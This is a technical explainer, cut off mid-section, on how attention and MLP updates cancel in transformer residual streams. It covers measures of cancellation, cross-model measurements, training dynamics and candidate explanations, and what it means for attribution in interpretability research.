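# Cancellation between attention and MLP updates in the residual stream, and its effect on attribution

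## What does it mean for two updates to cancel?

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. It keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, at each token position, revises it layer by layer, and uses the final version to make the prediction. Each component of the network computes an update and adds it to the vector. A later update can point against an earlier one, in which case the two partly cancel and their combined effect on the vector is small relative to the updates themselves, even when both are large.

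Cancellation between updates is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, where it causes the most trouble for attribution. Attribution scores each input word or internal component by how much it changed a chosen output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes auditing and debugging as the uses of scores for input words. Researchers use scores for internal components to choose which ones to test, edit or remove.

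Cancellation makes attribution scores ambiguous. If attention adds 3 to the model's score for a word and the next component subtracts 2.5, a researcher can defend either 3 or 0.5 as attention's share. Which is right depends partly on information that is not in the activations of a single run.

### From tokens to logits

The residual stream is the vector at each token position. Its width is fixed for each model, at 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. It starts as an embedding, which the model looks up for the token, and then passes through the layers, each of which has two sublayers.

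Attention moves information between positions through several parallel heads. Each head takes a weighted average of what it reads at the current position and earlier ones, then adds a projection of the result to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Before either sublayer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and applies the unembedding, a matrix that converts the vector into logits. There is one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

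In the standard sequential block, with normalisation left out of the notation, attention goes first and the MLP reads the result:

$$x' = x + a, \qquad a = \mathrm{Attn}(x)$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x' + m, \qquad m = \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

Applying these equations layer by layer shows that the final stream is the embedding plus the sum of every $a$ and every $m$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) made this sum the basis of much later work. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where components read and write information that persists unless another layer actively deletes it.

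A transformer block cannot overwrite a value the way a computer program can, because the old $x$ always reappears on the right-hand side with a coefficient of 1. To remove 3 units along some direction, a later component must write $-3$ units along it. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some components do this, such as MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so that each writes back the negative of what it reads. Their own analysis covered attention-only models of at most two layers, and they offered the idea as a conjecture.

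The additive equation describes one run exactly, but it does not predict another run in which one term is missing. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, accepts that any late state is a plain sum of updates, but argues that very little follows from this about the effect of changing one of them. Every later component reads the changed stream through a normalisation and usually a nonlinear function, and so writes something different. The note adds that even a network without residual connections is "linear" in this bookkeeping sense.

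### Blocks in which the MLP cannot see attention's update

Some models compute the two sublayers side by side from the same input:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x) + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

Models compute the two updates in parallel for speed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) explains that when a model is spread over many processors, each addition to the stream requires a round of communication, and the parallel form lets the processors combine both updates locally first. An earlier codebase had increased throughput by 15% this way, with comparable loss early in training. *Pythia* (2023), a suite of research models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, uses the same design, as does Google's PaLM (*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, 2022).

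For many purposes the difference is minor. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports experiments on Pythia models, with no strong effect expected from the parallel design. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint on tracing predictions to components, excludes the whole family because its readings assume that the MLP's input includes attention's output from the same layer. Oskin's approach is safer for studying cancellation. In a parallel block, $a$ and $m$ can still point in opposite directions, since both depend on $x$ and training can shape them to do so. But the MLP has no access to $a$, including any information attention brought in from other positions at that layer, so any response to $a$ must come from the next layer at the earliest.

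### Three ways to measure it

A small example will serve for all the measures. Suppose the stream has two dimensions instead of thousands, set normalisation aside, and let

$$x = (0, 4), \qquad a = (3, 1), \qquad m = (-2.5, 1)$$

After attention the stream is $(3, 5)$, and after the MLP it is $(0.5, 6)$. In this example, the first axis is the readout direction, which the model projects the stream onto to compute the logit of interest.

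The cosine between two updates is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from $-1$ (exactly opposed) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (aligned). Here the dot product is $-7.5 + 1 = -6.5$ and the cosine is $-0.76$. The preprint *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the cosine to whole layers (attention plus MLP). It treats positive values as reinforcement, values near zero as unrelated content, and negative values as one layer reversing another, and it reports an average of about $-0.2$ between adjacent layers in several model families. This is weaker opposition than $-0.76$, but even a small cosine can be far from chance when the vectors have many dimensions. The cosine between two independent random vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so at 4,096 dimensions a value of $-0.1$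 is about six standard deviations below zero.

What the cosine leaves out is size. An update equal to $-0.01a$ has a cosine of $-1$ with $a$ and removes one hundredth of it. The projection ratio, which Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, proposed for this purpose, puts size back in:

$$\mathrm{PR}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

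The projection coefficient $u \cdot v / \|v\|^2$ gives the proportion of $v$ present in $u$. If $u$ is the MLP's update and $v$ is attention's, the coefficient is $-6.5/10 = -0.65$, so the MLP removes 65% of what attention wrote, measured along attention's direction. Swapping the two gives $-0.90$ because the MLP's update is shorter, so a report of this ratio should state which update's squared norm is the denominator.

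Janiak and colleagues also used the ratio with the whole stream as $u$, to follow one component's output through the layers. A value near 1 suggests that the output is still there, and a value near 0 suggests that it is gone. In the example, the stream's ratio to $a$ is already 0.4 before attention writes anything, because $x$ happens to overlap with $a$. It rises to 1.4 after attention and falls to 0.75 after the MLP. The surviving share of attention's update is the final ratio minus the initial one, 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35, so reading the final ratio alone would overstate it as 75%. The ratio before the write therefore has to be recorded too.

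The third measure uses only the output. Each update adds a signed number to the chosen logit, here $+3$ from attention and $-2.5$ from the MLP. The net is their sum, 0.5, and the gross is the sum of their absolute values, 5.5, so the ratio of gross to net is 11.

In a real model the final normalisation has to come into this calculation. It divides the stream by a number $\rho$ that depends on every update at once, and the usual practice is to take $\rho$ from the actual run and hold it there. The logit then splits without remainder. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the split out for the margin between two candidate answers $y$ and $y'$:

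$$\mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y') = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, the $a_i$ are the attention heads' updates and the $m_l$ are the MLPs' updates. The readout direction $w$ is the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors, scaled by the learned gain of the final normalisation. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) also holds the denominator fixed, and in its worked example the components' scores add up to within 0.04 of a margin of 4.31 logits. A margin is usually a better target than a single logit, because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the prediction nor the margin. Since $\rho$ divides every term, it doesn't affect the ratio of gross to net.

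Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) call this ratio the cancellation in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. It equals 1 when all parts share a sign and grows without limit as the net approaches zero. Other papers report only the opposing part. Oskin, for instance, found that the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net across eighteen models. If the opposing part is $r$ times a positive net, the supporting part must be $r + 1$ times the net, so the gross is $2r + 1$ times the net. Oskin's median of 7 therefore corresponds to a cancellation of 15. In the two-dimensional example, $r$ is 5, which gives the same cancellation of 11 as before.

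Neither figure means much unless we know how finely the model was divided. Oskin divides each model into tens of thousands of parts, each a single MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. If attention's $+3$ in the example were the sum of two heads writing $+5$ and $-2$, counting the heads separately would raise the gross from 5.5 to 9.5 and leave the net at 0.5. In any network, a finer division can only raise the gross or leave it unchanged. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Splitting a neuron's contribution into 16,384 separate paths instead of 128 connections made the ratio roughly three times as large. A ratio for whole sublayers is therefore a different quantity from a ratio for single neurons, and a comparison between models needs the same division in both.

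### Opposed overall, agreed on the logit

The cosine depends on all the dimensions of the stream and the contribution depends on only one, so the two measures can give opposite results. With the first axis still as the readout, suppose attention writes $(1, 3)$ and the MLP writes $(1, -3)$. The cosine is $-0.8$, and most of each update cancels in the sum. Yet both updates add $+1$ to the logit, so the gross equals the net. If the MLP writes $(-1, 3)$ instead, the cosine is $+0.8$, which indicates strong reinforcement, but the contributions are $+1$ and $-1$ and the net is zero.

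*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer, two-head model trained to choose between two names. One head writes roughly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the other along the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's. Their outputs reinforce each other on the correct name and roughly cancel on the incorrect one. If the two name directions are orthogonal and equally long, their sum and difference are also orthogonal. The cosine between the heads' outputs would then be zero, which would not reveal that they cancel on one logit and add on the other.

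A claim that two updates cancel needs to specify either a direction or that it concerns the vectors as a whole. Layers whose updates have a negative average cosine don't necessarily push the prediction in opposite directions, and a large ratio of gross to net on one logit does not show that the updates cancel in general.

### Two models with the same activations

In the earlier example, where $a = (3, 1)$ and $m = (-2.5, 1)$, the MLP might have produced its update in either of two ways. In the responding version, it reads the first coordinate of attention's update and writes $-5/6$ of it, which is $-2.5$ for an input of 3. In the independent version, it writes $-2.5$ to the first coordinate in response to something else in the stream, and would do so whatever attention wrote. Both versions write 1 to the second coordinate. On this input, every vector is the same in both versions, and so are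 the cosine, the projection ratio, the gross and the net.

The models come apart only when someone changes attention's update. Removing it gives the following first coordinates:

| Version | MLP writes, attention present | Logit | MLP writes, attention removed | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

In the independent version, removing attention's update lowers the output logit from 0.5 to $-2.5$, a drop of 3. In the responding version, removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, because the MLP cancels five sixths of whatever attention writes to the first coordinate. A trained MLP can also combine the two behaviors. If it writes half the negative of attention's first coordinate plus a constant $-1$, its update is again $-2.5$, but removing attention's update lowers the logit by 1.5.

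Only a response of this kind counts as erasure, which Janiak and colleagues define in three steps: a component writes, later components use what it wrote, and an erasing component then reads the same content and writes its negative. When two components independently produce opposing updates from separate evidence, the cancellation is better described as a disagreement, and the output reflects the balance between them.

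More inputs alone do not distinguish these versions of cancellation. Suppose that across a thousand texts the MLP's first coordinate falls whenever attention's rises. An MLP that responds to attention's update would produce that pattern, but so would one that ignores the update and depends on the same feature of $x$ as attention does. The same correlation could appear in a parallel block, where the MLP has no access to $a$. The test is to remove the earlier update from the later component's input and see whether the opposition disappears, as Janiak and colleagues did for a set of heads in a four-layer model.

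### The other meaning of interference

"Interference" can also mean unwanted overlap between features, which is easy to confuse with the first meaning. A model seems to represent far more features (recognisable properties of the text, such as "this is French") than its stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The model cannot give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others, so the directions overlap, and a component that detects one feature also picks up traces of others.

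If three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and an update writes one unit along the first, a component that reads along the second gets $-0.5$, even though no update was written for the second feature. Nothing cancels here, because there is only one update. In the worked example, by contrast, two updates opposed each other along one axis, and there were no crowded features.

Both kinds can occur in one prediction. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer model that represents 4,096 tokens and 4,096 learned features in a 256-dimensional residual stream. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The note treats that connection as a by-product of fitting so many tokens and features into so few dimensions.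 The connection does little harm because attention and the MLP lower the score for "utions" by writing negatively along its readout direction, and "E" scores higher.

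## How much do updates cancel in trained models?

In five of seven families of open-weight language models, a layer's update tends to point partly opposite to the update from the layer just before it. Patrawala and colleagues found this by running the models on about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and measuring the cosine between each pair of layers' updates at the same token, averaged over tokens. Earlier work on image transformers had found averages that were zero or positive, as expected if later layers only add new content or reinforce what is already there.

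Updates from adjacent layers had negative cosine similarity in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The reported average was about $-0.2$, with typical values between $-0.3$ and $-0.15$ and a minimum of $-0.4$. Updates from layers two or more steps apart were mostly orthogonal or positively aligned. The opposition between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network, and it also appeared in instruction-tuned versions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no consistent opposition between adjacent layers.

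### What a cosine of −0.2 amounts to

Suppose that two updates $u$ and $v$ have the same length $r$ and a cosine of $c$. The length of their sum is

$$\lVert u + v \rVert = r\sqrt{2 + 2c}$$

Two orthogonal updates therefore sum to a vector of length $1.414r$. At $c = -0.2$ the length is $1.265r$, about 11% shorter, and at the extreme of $-0.4$ it is $1.095r$, or 23% shorter. As a projection ratio, a cosine of $-0.2$ between equally long updates means that the later one removes 20% of the earlier one. But only 4% of the later update's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the earlier update, and the other 96% is orthogonal to it. Reversing the previous layer is thus a small part of what a typical layer writes.

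A modest average cosine can hide the complete removal of a feature. The later layer might write $-0.2$ times the whole earlier update, or it might exactly reverse one orthogonal component that holds a fifth of the earlier update's squared length and leave the remainder alone. Both give a cosine of $-0.2$ if the two updates have equal length and everything else the later layer writes is orthogonal to both that component and the remainder. A feature aligned with that component would be weakened by a fifth in the first case and removed in the second.

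Chance is unlikely to explain these values. Comparing them with independent random vectors, which puts $-0.1$ six standard deviations below the mean, overstates how unusual they are, because real updates do not use all dimensions evenly. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B where the opposition is most active, Patrawala and colleagues found that 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of the variance in a layer's updates. They therefore built a second baseline from real updates, pairing one layer's update at one token with the next layer's update at a different token. This keeps each layer's usual directions but breaks the link between the two updates. The cosines between these pairs had a mean of $-0.004$ and a standard deviation of 0.033, roughly the spread of independent vectors in 940 dimensions. Against this baseline, $-0.1$ is three standard deviations below the mean and $-0.2$ is six.

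The near-zero mean of the mismatched pairs also rules out the possibility that cancellation in this model comes from one layer always writing the same fixed vector and the next always removing it. In that case, the mismatched pairs would have a negative mean too.

The distribution of matched cosines across tokens and layers has a large peak near $-0.2$ and a smaller one near $+0.1$, with a dip around $-0.1$. Patrawala and colleagues use the dip as their cutoff, counting any adjacent pair below $-0.1$ as correction. The second peak is some evidence that opposing pairs are a distinct group and not just the lower tail of a single distribution. It also makes the headline figure look odd, because a distribution with these two peaks would normally average well above $-0.2$.

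### A second measurement, with controls

In the preprint *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) ran the first study's released code on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using about a million tokens. They averaged over sixteen pairs of adjacent layers, roughly layers 4 to 20 of 32, where the first study had located the effect. The mean was $-0.123$ for the instruction-tuned model and $-0.133$ for the base model, compared with about $-0.2$ in the first study. Only the strongest pair, layers 11 and 12, reached that level, with $-0.212$ in the instruction-tuned model and $-0.229$ in the base model.

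The mean over all 31 adjacent pairs was $-0.025$, which implies that the fifteen pairs outside the window average about $+0.08$. The figure of $-0.2$ thus fairly describes the strongest pairs in this model, and perhaps the peak of the distribution, since Dam and Gopalakrishnan found a most common value of $-0.17$ and a mean of $-0.139$ in the base model on similar text. For two updates of equal length, a cosine of $-0.123$ makes the sum 6% shorter than it would be if they were orthogonal, compared with 11% for a cosine of $-0.2$.

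Their larger change was to the measure. A cosine gives larger coordinates more weight, and in trained transformers a few coordinates are very large at every token. The first token of a text can also have activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The controlled cosine therefore drops the first position, sets the five coordinates with the largest average absolute updates to zero, and subtracts each layer's average update over all tokens from that layer's updates.

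The last step can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose one layer writes $(2, 1)$ at one token and $(2, -1)$ at another, while the next layer writes $(2, -1)$ and $(2, 1)$. The raw cosine is $(4 - 1)/5 = 0.6$ at both tokens. Both layers have the same average update, $(2, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ at the first token and the reverse at the second. These remainders point in opposite directions at each token, so the controlled cosine is $-1$.

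Dam and Gopalakrishnan applied this to sixteen models on sixteen web documents of 192 tokens each. The table averages over the same relative window of layers in each model, except in the column for all adjacent pairs. The last column is the average projection ratio of the next layer's update onto the earlier one after the controls. A value of $-0.244$ means the next layer removes a net 24% of the earlier update.

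| Model | Raw cosine | Controlled cosine | Controlled, all pairs | Net share added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.181 | −0.222 | −0.117 | −0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.172 | −0.184 | −0.079 | −0.189 |
| OLMo-1B | −0.168 | −0.170 | −0.115 | −0.175 |
| Pythia-160m | −0.105 | −0.155 | −0.159 | −0.165 |
| Gemma-2B | −0.015 | −0.145 | −0.032 | −0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.118 | −0.127 | −0.043 | −0.135 |
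| Phi-3-mini | +0.083 | −0.052 | +0.015 | −0.048 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.031 | −0.041 | +0.025 | −0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.026 | −0.035 | +0.014 | −0.036 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.024 | −0.029 | +0.020 | −0.010 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.063 | +0.031 | +0.091 | +0.076 |
| ProSparse-7B | −0.218 | +0.055 | −0.008 | +0.067 |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | +0.089 | +0.073 | +0.077 | +0.089 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.188 | +0.091 | +0.154 | +0.100 |
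| GPT-2 | +0.220 | +0.148 | +0.202 | +0.178 |
| OPT-1.3B | +0.225 | +0.212 | +0.255 | +0.251 |

For Llama 3.1 8B the controls barely change the cosine ($-0.118$ raw, $-0.127$ controlled), as expected from the mismatched pairs, so they don't explain the gap between about $-0.2$ and $-0.123$ in that model. In three other models the controls change the conclusion. Phi-3-mini goes from reinforcement to mild cancellation once the average over tokens is removed. ProSparse-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B retrained with a different activation function, shifts in the opposite direction, because its strong raw value of $-0.218$ comes from a component that all tokens share. In Gemma-2B a single coordinate masks the opposition, and setting it to zero moves the cosine from $-0.015$ to $-0.121$.

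Patrawala and colleagues saw a more pronounced pattern in Gemma 2 than in the first Gemma, which they compared because Gemma 2 also normalises each sublayer's output. Gemma-2B is a first-generation model, and they used raw cosines, so that one oversized coordinate could account for part of the difference.

After these results, reporting how much a given model cancels looks more informative than listing which families cancel and which do not. Mistral-7B, whose family was among the five, has a controlled cosine of $-0.035$, which is closer to zero than that of Phi-3-mini, whose family was not. The negative values in the table differ by a factor of more than seven.

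The two versions of the cosine suit different purposes. The shared component is part of the stream and affects the length of the sum and everything that reads it, but the controlled cosine is the better guide to whether a layer opposes what its predecessor wrote about this particular token. The controlled values are also stable. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan moved from 16 to 64 documents, no average changed by more than 0.002 in the fifteen models they rechecked, and on Wikipedia text all sixteen models kept the same sign for the net share.

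### Models whose layers reinforce each other

Twelve of the sixteen models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies one linear function of its input by another that has passed through an activation function. Two of the twelve, ReluLLaMA-7B and ProSparse-7B, are conversions of Llama-2-7B to a different activation function, and under the controls neither cancels in the window. Nine of the ten unconverted gated models cancel there, some only slightly. Of the four models without gates, only Pythia-160m does. Its parallel blocks don't prevent this, because the measure compares whole layers and each layer's input includes the previous layer's full update.

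OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture of experts, is the only unconverted gated model whose updates do not cancel. Each layer of a mixture of experts holds many MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (eight of 64 in OLMoE). OLMoE's controlled cosine is $+0.031$. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also measured OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses four of 32 experts per token, and found $+0.187$, with positive values at all 23 adjacent pairs. They measured the released, post-trained model with its expert weights compressed to 4 bits, and do not count it among the sixteen.

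Two models are too few to show that mixture-of-experts models in general do not cancel. The preprint compares neither with a dense model trained in the same way, so something other than the experts may explain the lack of cancellation. OLMoE's controlled cosine was also still falling when training ended, having dropped from $+0.193$ at an early checkpoint to $+0.031$, and a longer run might have taken it below zero.

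Dam and Gopalakrishnan's measurements also leave a gap at larger sizes, since gpt-oss-20b is the only model with more than 8 billion parameters. The largest models in their table don't show the most cancellation. For example, Llama-3.2-1B is at $-0.222$ and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is at $-0.127$. However, this pair is a poor test of scale because the 1B model is a pruned and distilled relative of the 8B model.

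### Where in the network

Cancellation occurs mainly in the early and middle layers. In the nine gated models that cancel, between 69% and 100% of the adjacent pairs in the window have a negative controlled cosine, compared with 35% to 87% of all adjacent pairs. Four of the nine (TinyLlama, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini) have a positive average over all adjacent pairs. In Mistral-7B, for example, the average shows slight reinforcement over the full depth but slight cancellation over the window.

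The original finding that only neighbouring layers oppose each other needs a small correction, because layers further apart also do so in some models, though much more weakly. In the ten unconverted gated models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found controlled cosines between $-0.062$ and $+0.063$ for layers two apart, with five of the ten still negative. For layers three apart, the range was $-0.047$ to $+0.037$, and four were negative.

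A cosine also ignores how large the updates are relative to the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the size of each sublayer's update with that of the stream, and found that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less than those in the first half, with a sharp change between the halves. The late-layer updates that reinforce each other are therefore small relative to the stream, while opposition occurs mostly where updates still change the stream considerably.

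### Attention and MLPs taken separately

A whole layer's update mixes two sublayers, and opposition between layers could come from either. Patrawala and colleagues repeated their analysis with attention and MLP updates kept apart:

| Earlier update | Later update | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention in a later layer | Positive |
| MLP | MLP in the next layer | Negative |
| Attention | MLP in the same layer | Negative |
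| Attention | MLP in a later layer | Negative |
| MLP | Attention in a later layer | Negative |

MLP updates oppose earlier updates from both attention and MLPs. Attention updates oppose earlier MLP updates but align with earlier attention updates. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that both contribute to the opposition, MLPs more than attention. They present these results as heatmaps, without an average for any of the five rows, so the direction of the effect within a layer is clearer than its size.

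Dam and Gopalakrishnan measure a related split. They take one layer's whole update and record how much the next layer's attention and MLP each write along it, as a fraction of its length. In Llama-3.2-1B, the next layer's attention removes 2% of the earlier update and its MLP removes 22%. The shares are about 1% and 13% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 4% and 14% in OLMo-1B, and 6% and 13% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In Gemma-2B, attention removes more than the MLP, 9% against 6%. In the other four gated models that cancel, attention adds slightly to the earlier update and only the MLP removes any of it. The MLP therefore removes more than attention in eight of the nine models, but Gemma-2B differs enough that this can't be assumed for a model that hasn't been measured.

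In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) measured how MLPs change the degree to which each token's vector draws on the other tokens. They found that the residual connection and normalisation around an MLP tend to cancel much of that change. "Cancel" has a looser meaning here, since the vectors don't have to be opposed. A small update added to a large stream leaves the stream nearly unchanged, so the MLP has less effect even if its update is orthogonal to the stream.

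A further contrast between the sublayers concerns how spread out the token vectors are. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, computes the covariance between every two token positions in a prompt and summarises the result by its effective rank,

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38. In the models Eliasof studied, this number falls to a minimum somewhere inside the network and then rises again.

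At the layer with the minimum, attention raised the effective rank by about 5% and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. The signs were the same for both models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. The 95% intervals are wide (1% to 11% for attention, 2% to 13% for the MLP), and the result covers only that one layer in each model.

An MLP can lower the effective rank without writing a vector opposite to attention's. It can do so by adding variance along the direction that already dominates, and its update could then be orthogonal to attention's or even aligned with it. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each block, so the MLP cannot be reacting to a rank increase that attention has just caused. Eliasof's result is consistent with the two sublayers affecting the stream in different ways, but it does not measure how much of one update the other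 removes.

### Tokens and context length

The amount of cancellation depends on the token. Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write answers to 100 requests for essays, memos, letters and similar texts, about 79,000 tokens in total. For each token, they counted how many of the 31 adjacent layer pairs had a cosine below $-0.1$. Newlines averaged 12.4 such pairs, and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Counts were generally high for numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation, and low for ordinary content words such as "community" and "training". The marker that opens every text had no opposing pairs.

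Some of the highest entries are weaker evidence than they look. "Jul" and "Today" each occurred exactly 100 times, once per request, with a standard error of 0.00. A fixed date line at the top of every conversation would produce this pattern, and if that is the cause, each entry describes one context measured 100 times. The newline entry is stronger evidence, with 228 occurrences and a standard error of 0.10. Even for the low-scoring words, the updates oppose each other in about a quarter of the layer pairs, so opposition happens nearly everywhere and tokens differ in how often it occurs.

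Patrawala and colleagues suggest that high-scoring tokens are those whose meaning depends most on what came before, such as a colon or a digit inside a long number. If so, cancellation should increase later in a text, where there is more context. In 2,000 long WikiText documents, they found about one additional opposing pair for every 1,000 tokens of context.

That change is small, one pair in 31, and the average cosine barely changes with position. In the base Llama 3.1 8B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found a raw window average of $-0.133$ over positions 1 to 192 and $-0.141$ over positions 1,024 to 2,048. The two results are compatible, since a slight downward shift carries some pairs across a fixed cutoff while barely changing the mean. For most purposes, a measurement on short texts also applies to texts of this length.

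### When cancellation appears in training

Untrained models do not show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven checkpoints from the training of OLMo 7B. At step 33,000, 5% of the way through, adjacent layers had no consistent opposition. By step 135,500, at 21% and about half a trillion tokens, negative values had begun to appear between layers in the middle of the network, and they grew stronger and spread to more layers until the end of pretraining. OLMo 2 showed the same progression at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The opposition exists before any fine-tuning, so training a model to follow instructions cannot have caused it. The measurements used a single text of about 500 tokens, a programming tutorial, though the choice of text reportedly made little difference.

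Dam and Gopalakrishnan used the controlled cosine and more checkpoints to date the change in a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to between 33 and 64 billion tokens. This is much earlier than half a trillion, but the models differ in size, and an average below zero is a more sensitive sign than a pattern visible on a heatmap. TinyLlama-1.1B didn't cross zero until between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Its developers documented a data-loading problem shortly before that point in training, which may have affected the timing. OLMoE had still not crossed zero after 5.1 trillion tokens.

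These runs show no common threshold, and there is only one run per model, but they do make short experiments hard to interpret. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained their own models with 51 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, and a pair with 125 million parameters on 12 billion tokens, and none developed cancellation between adjacent layers. Either the models were too small or their training stopped well before the point at which cancellation began in OLMo-1B.

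## Why do later updates oppose earlier ones?

In models with gated MLPs, most of the opposition between adjacent layers seems to come from a general contraction. Each MLP writes against most of the directions it reads, regardless of which component wrote them. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan analyzed, the MLPs remove between 15% and 46% of what they read, averaged over directions. On this account, the previous layer's update shrinks because the MLP shrinks most of what is in the stream.

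Earlier explanations held that later updates oppose earlier ones for a purpose, such as clearing space or rejecting wrong guesses. A general contraction fits more of the measurements than any of these explanations. But the evidence for it comes from a single preprint by two researchers, and some later components suppress particular content in a way that it cannot explain.

### Freeing space in the stream

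In the oldest explanation, the residual stream is a limited memory that all layers share. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that some components delete old information, which makes room for new information.

Patrawala and colleagues argue that the timing of the opposition doesn't fit the idea that later updates delete earlier ones to free space. Any later layer could free the space, so it would make sense to wait until several layers had used the information. But the opposition they found occurs mostly in the very next layer, so only one layer could use the information before part of it was deleted.

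MLPs continue to oppose an update beyond the next layer, which weakens this objection. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed an update two layers on, the MLP there opposed it 90% to 95% as strongly, per unit of update, as the MLP in the next layer had. The cosine between updates two layers apart is near zero because the layer in between has usually removed part of the first update, so the later MLP also opposes that removal, and because attention in the later layer writes more along the first update.

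A better objection, at least for gated models, is that the neurons Elhage and colleagues suspected of deleting information are uncommon in the early and middle layers, where most cancellation occurs. These neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the two sets of weights in twelve gated models. In the early and middle layers, the median neuron's output weights point partly along its input weights. Neurons with opposed weights become common only later, mostly in the last few layers.

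### Overshooting because normalisation hides the stream's length

Most of these models apply RMSNorm before each sublayer:

$$z = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{n}\,x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Here $n$ is the width of the stream, $\gamma$ is a learned gain for each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Doubling $x$ leaves $z$ unchanged, so the sublayer's output does not depend on the stream's length. But the same update changes the direction of a longer stream less. An update of length 1, at right angles to the stream, turns a stream of length 10 by 5.7 degrees and a stream of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees.

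A sublayer that can't detect the residual stream's length might learn to write too much, so that its update still has an effect when the stream is long. The next layer might then learn to remove the excess. Patrawala and colleagues raise this possibility but give two reasons to doubt that it fully explains the opposition. First, if the update were simply too long, the next layer would need to shrink all of it, but they found that the next layer reverses some parts and strengthens others. Second, the opposition also appears in models with different normalisation. Gemma 2 normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input, which should make the stream's length more predictable. OLMo 2 normalises the output and two intermediate quantities inside attention, but not the input.

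OLMo 2 is the stronger counterexample because its sublayers' inputs retain the stream's length. Normalisation may still affect how strongly later updates oppose earlier ones. RMSNorm divides by the stream's length, so when the stream is longer, a given update changes the MLP's input less and produces a smaller response from the MLP.

### Propose-and-reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer uses the additional context it gets through attention to remove the ones that don't fit. In their example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", and the next layer would then remove all but "million".

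They state that they did not test this hypothesis. Their experiments test two weaker claims that the hypothesis requires: that the next layer responds to the previous update, and that it treats different parts of that update differently.

To test for a response, they rescaled the previous layer's update $v$ in the input to the next layer, replacing $x + v$ with

$$x + (1 + \alpha)v$$

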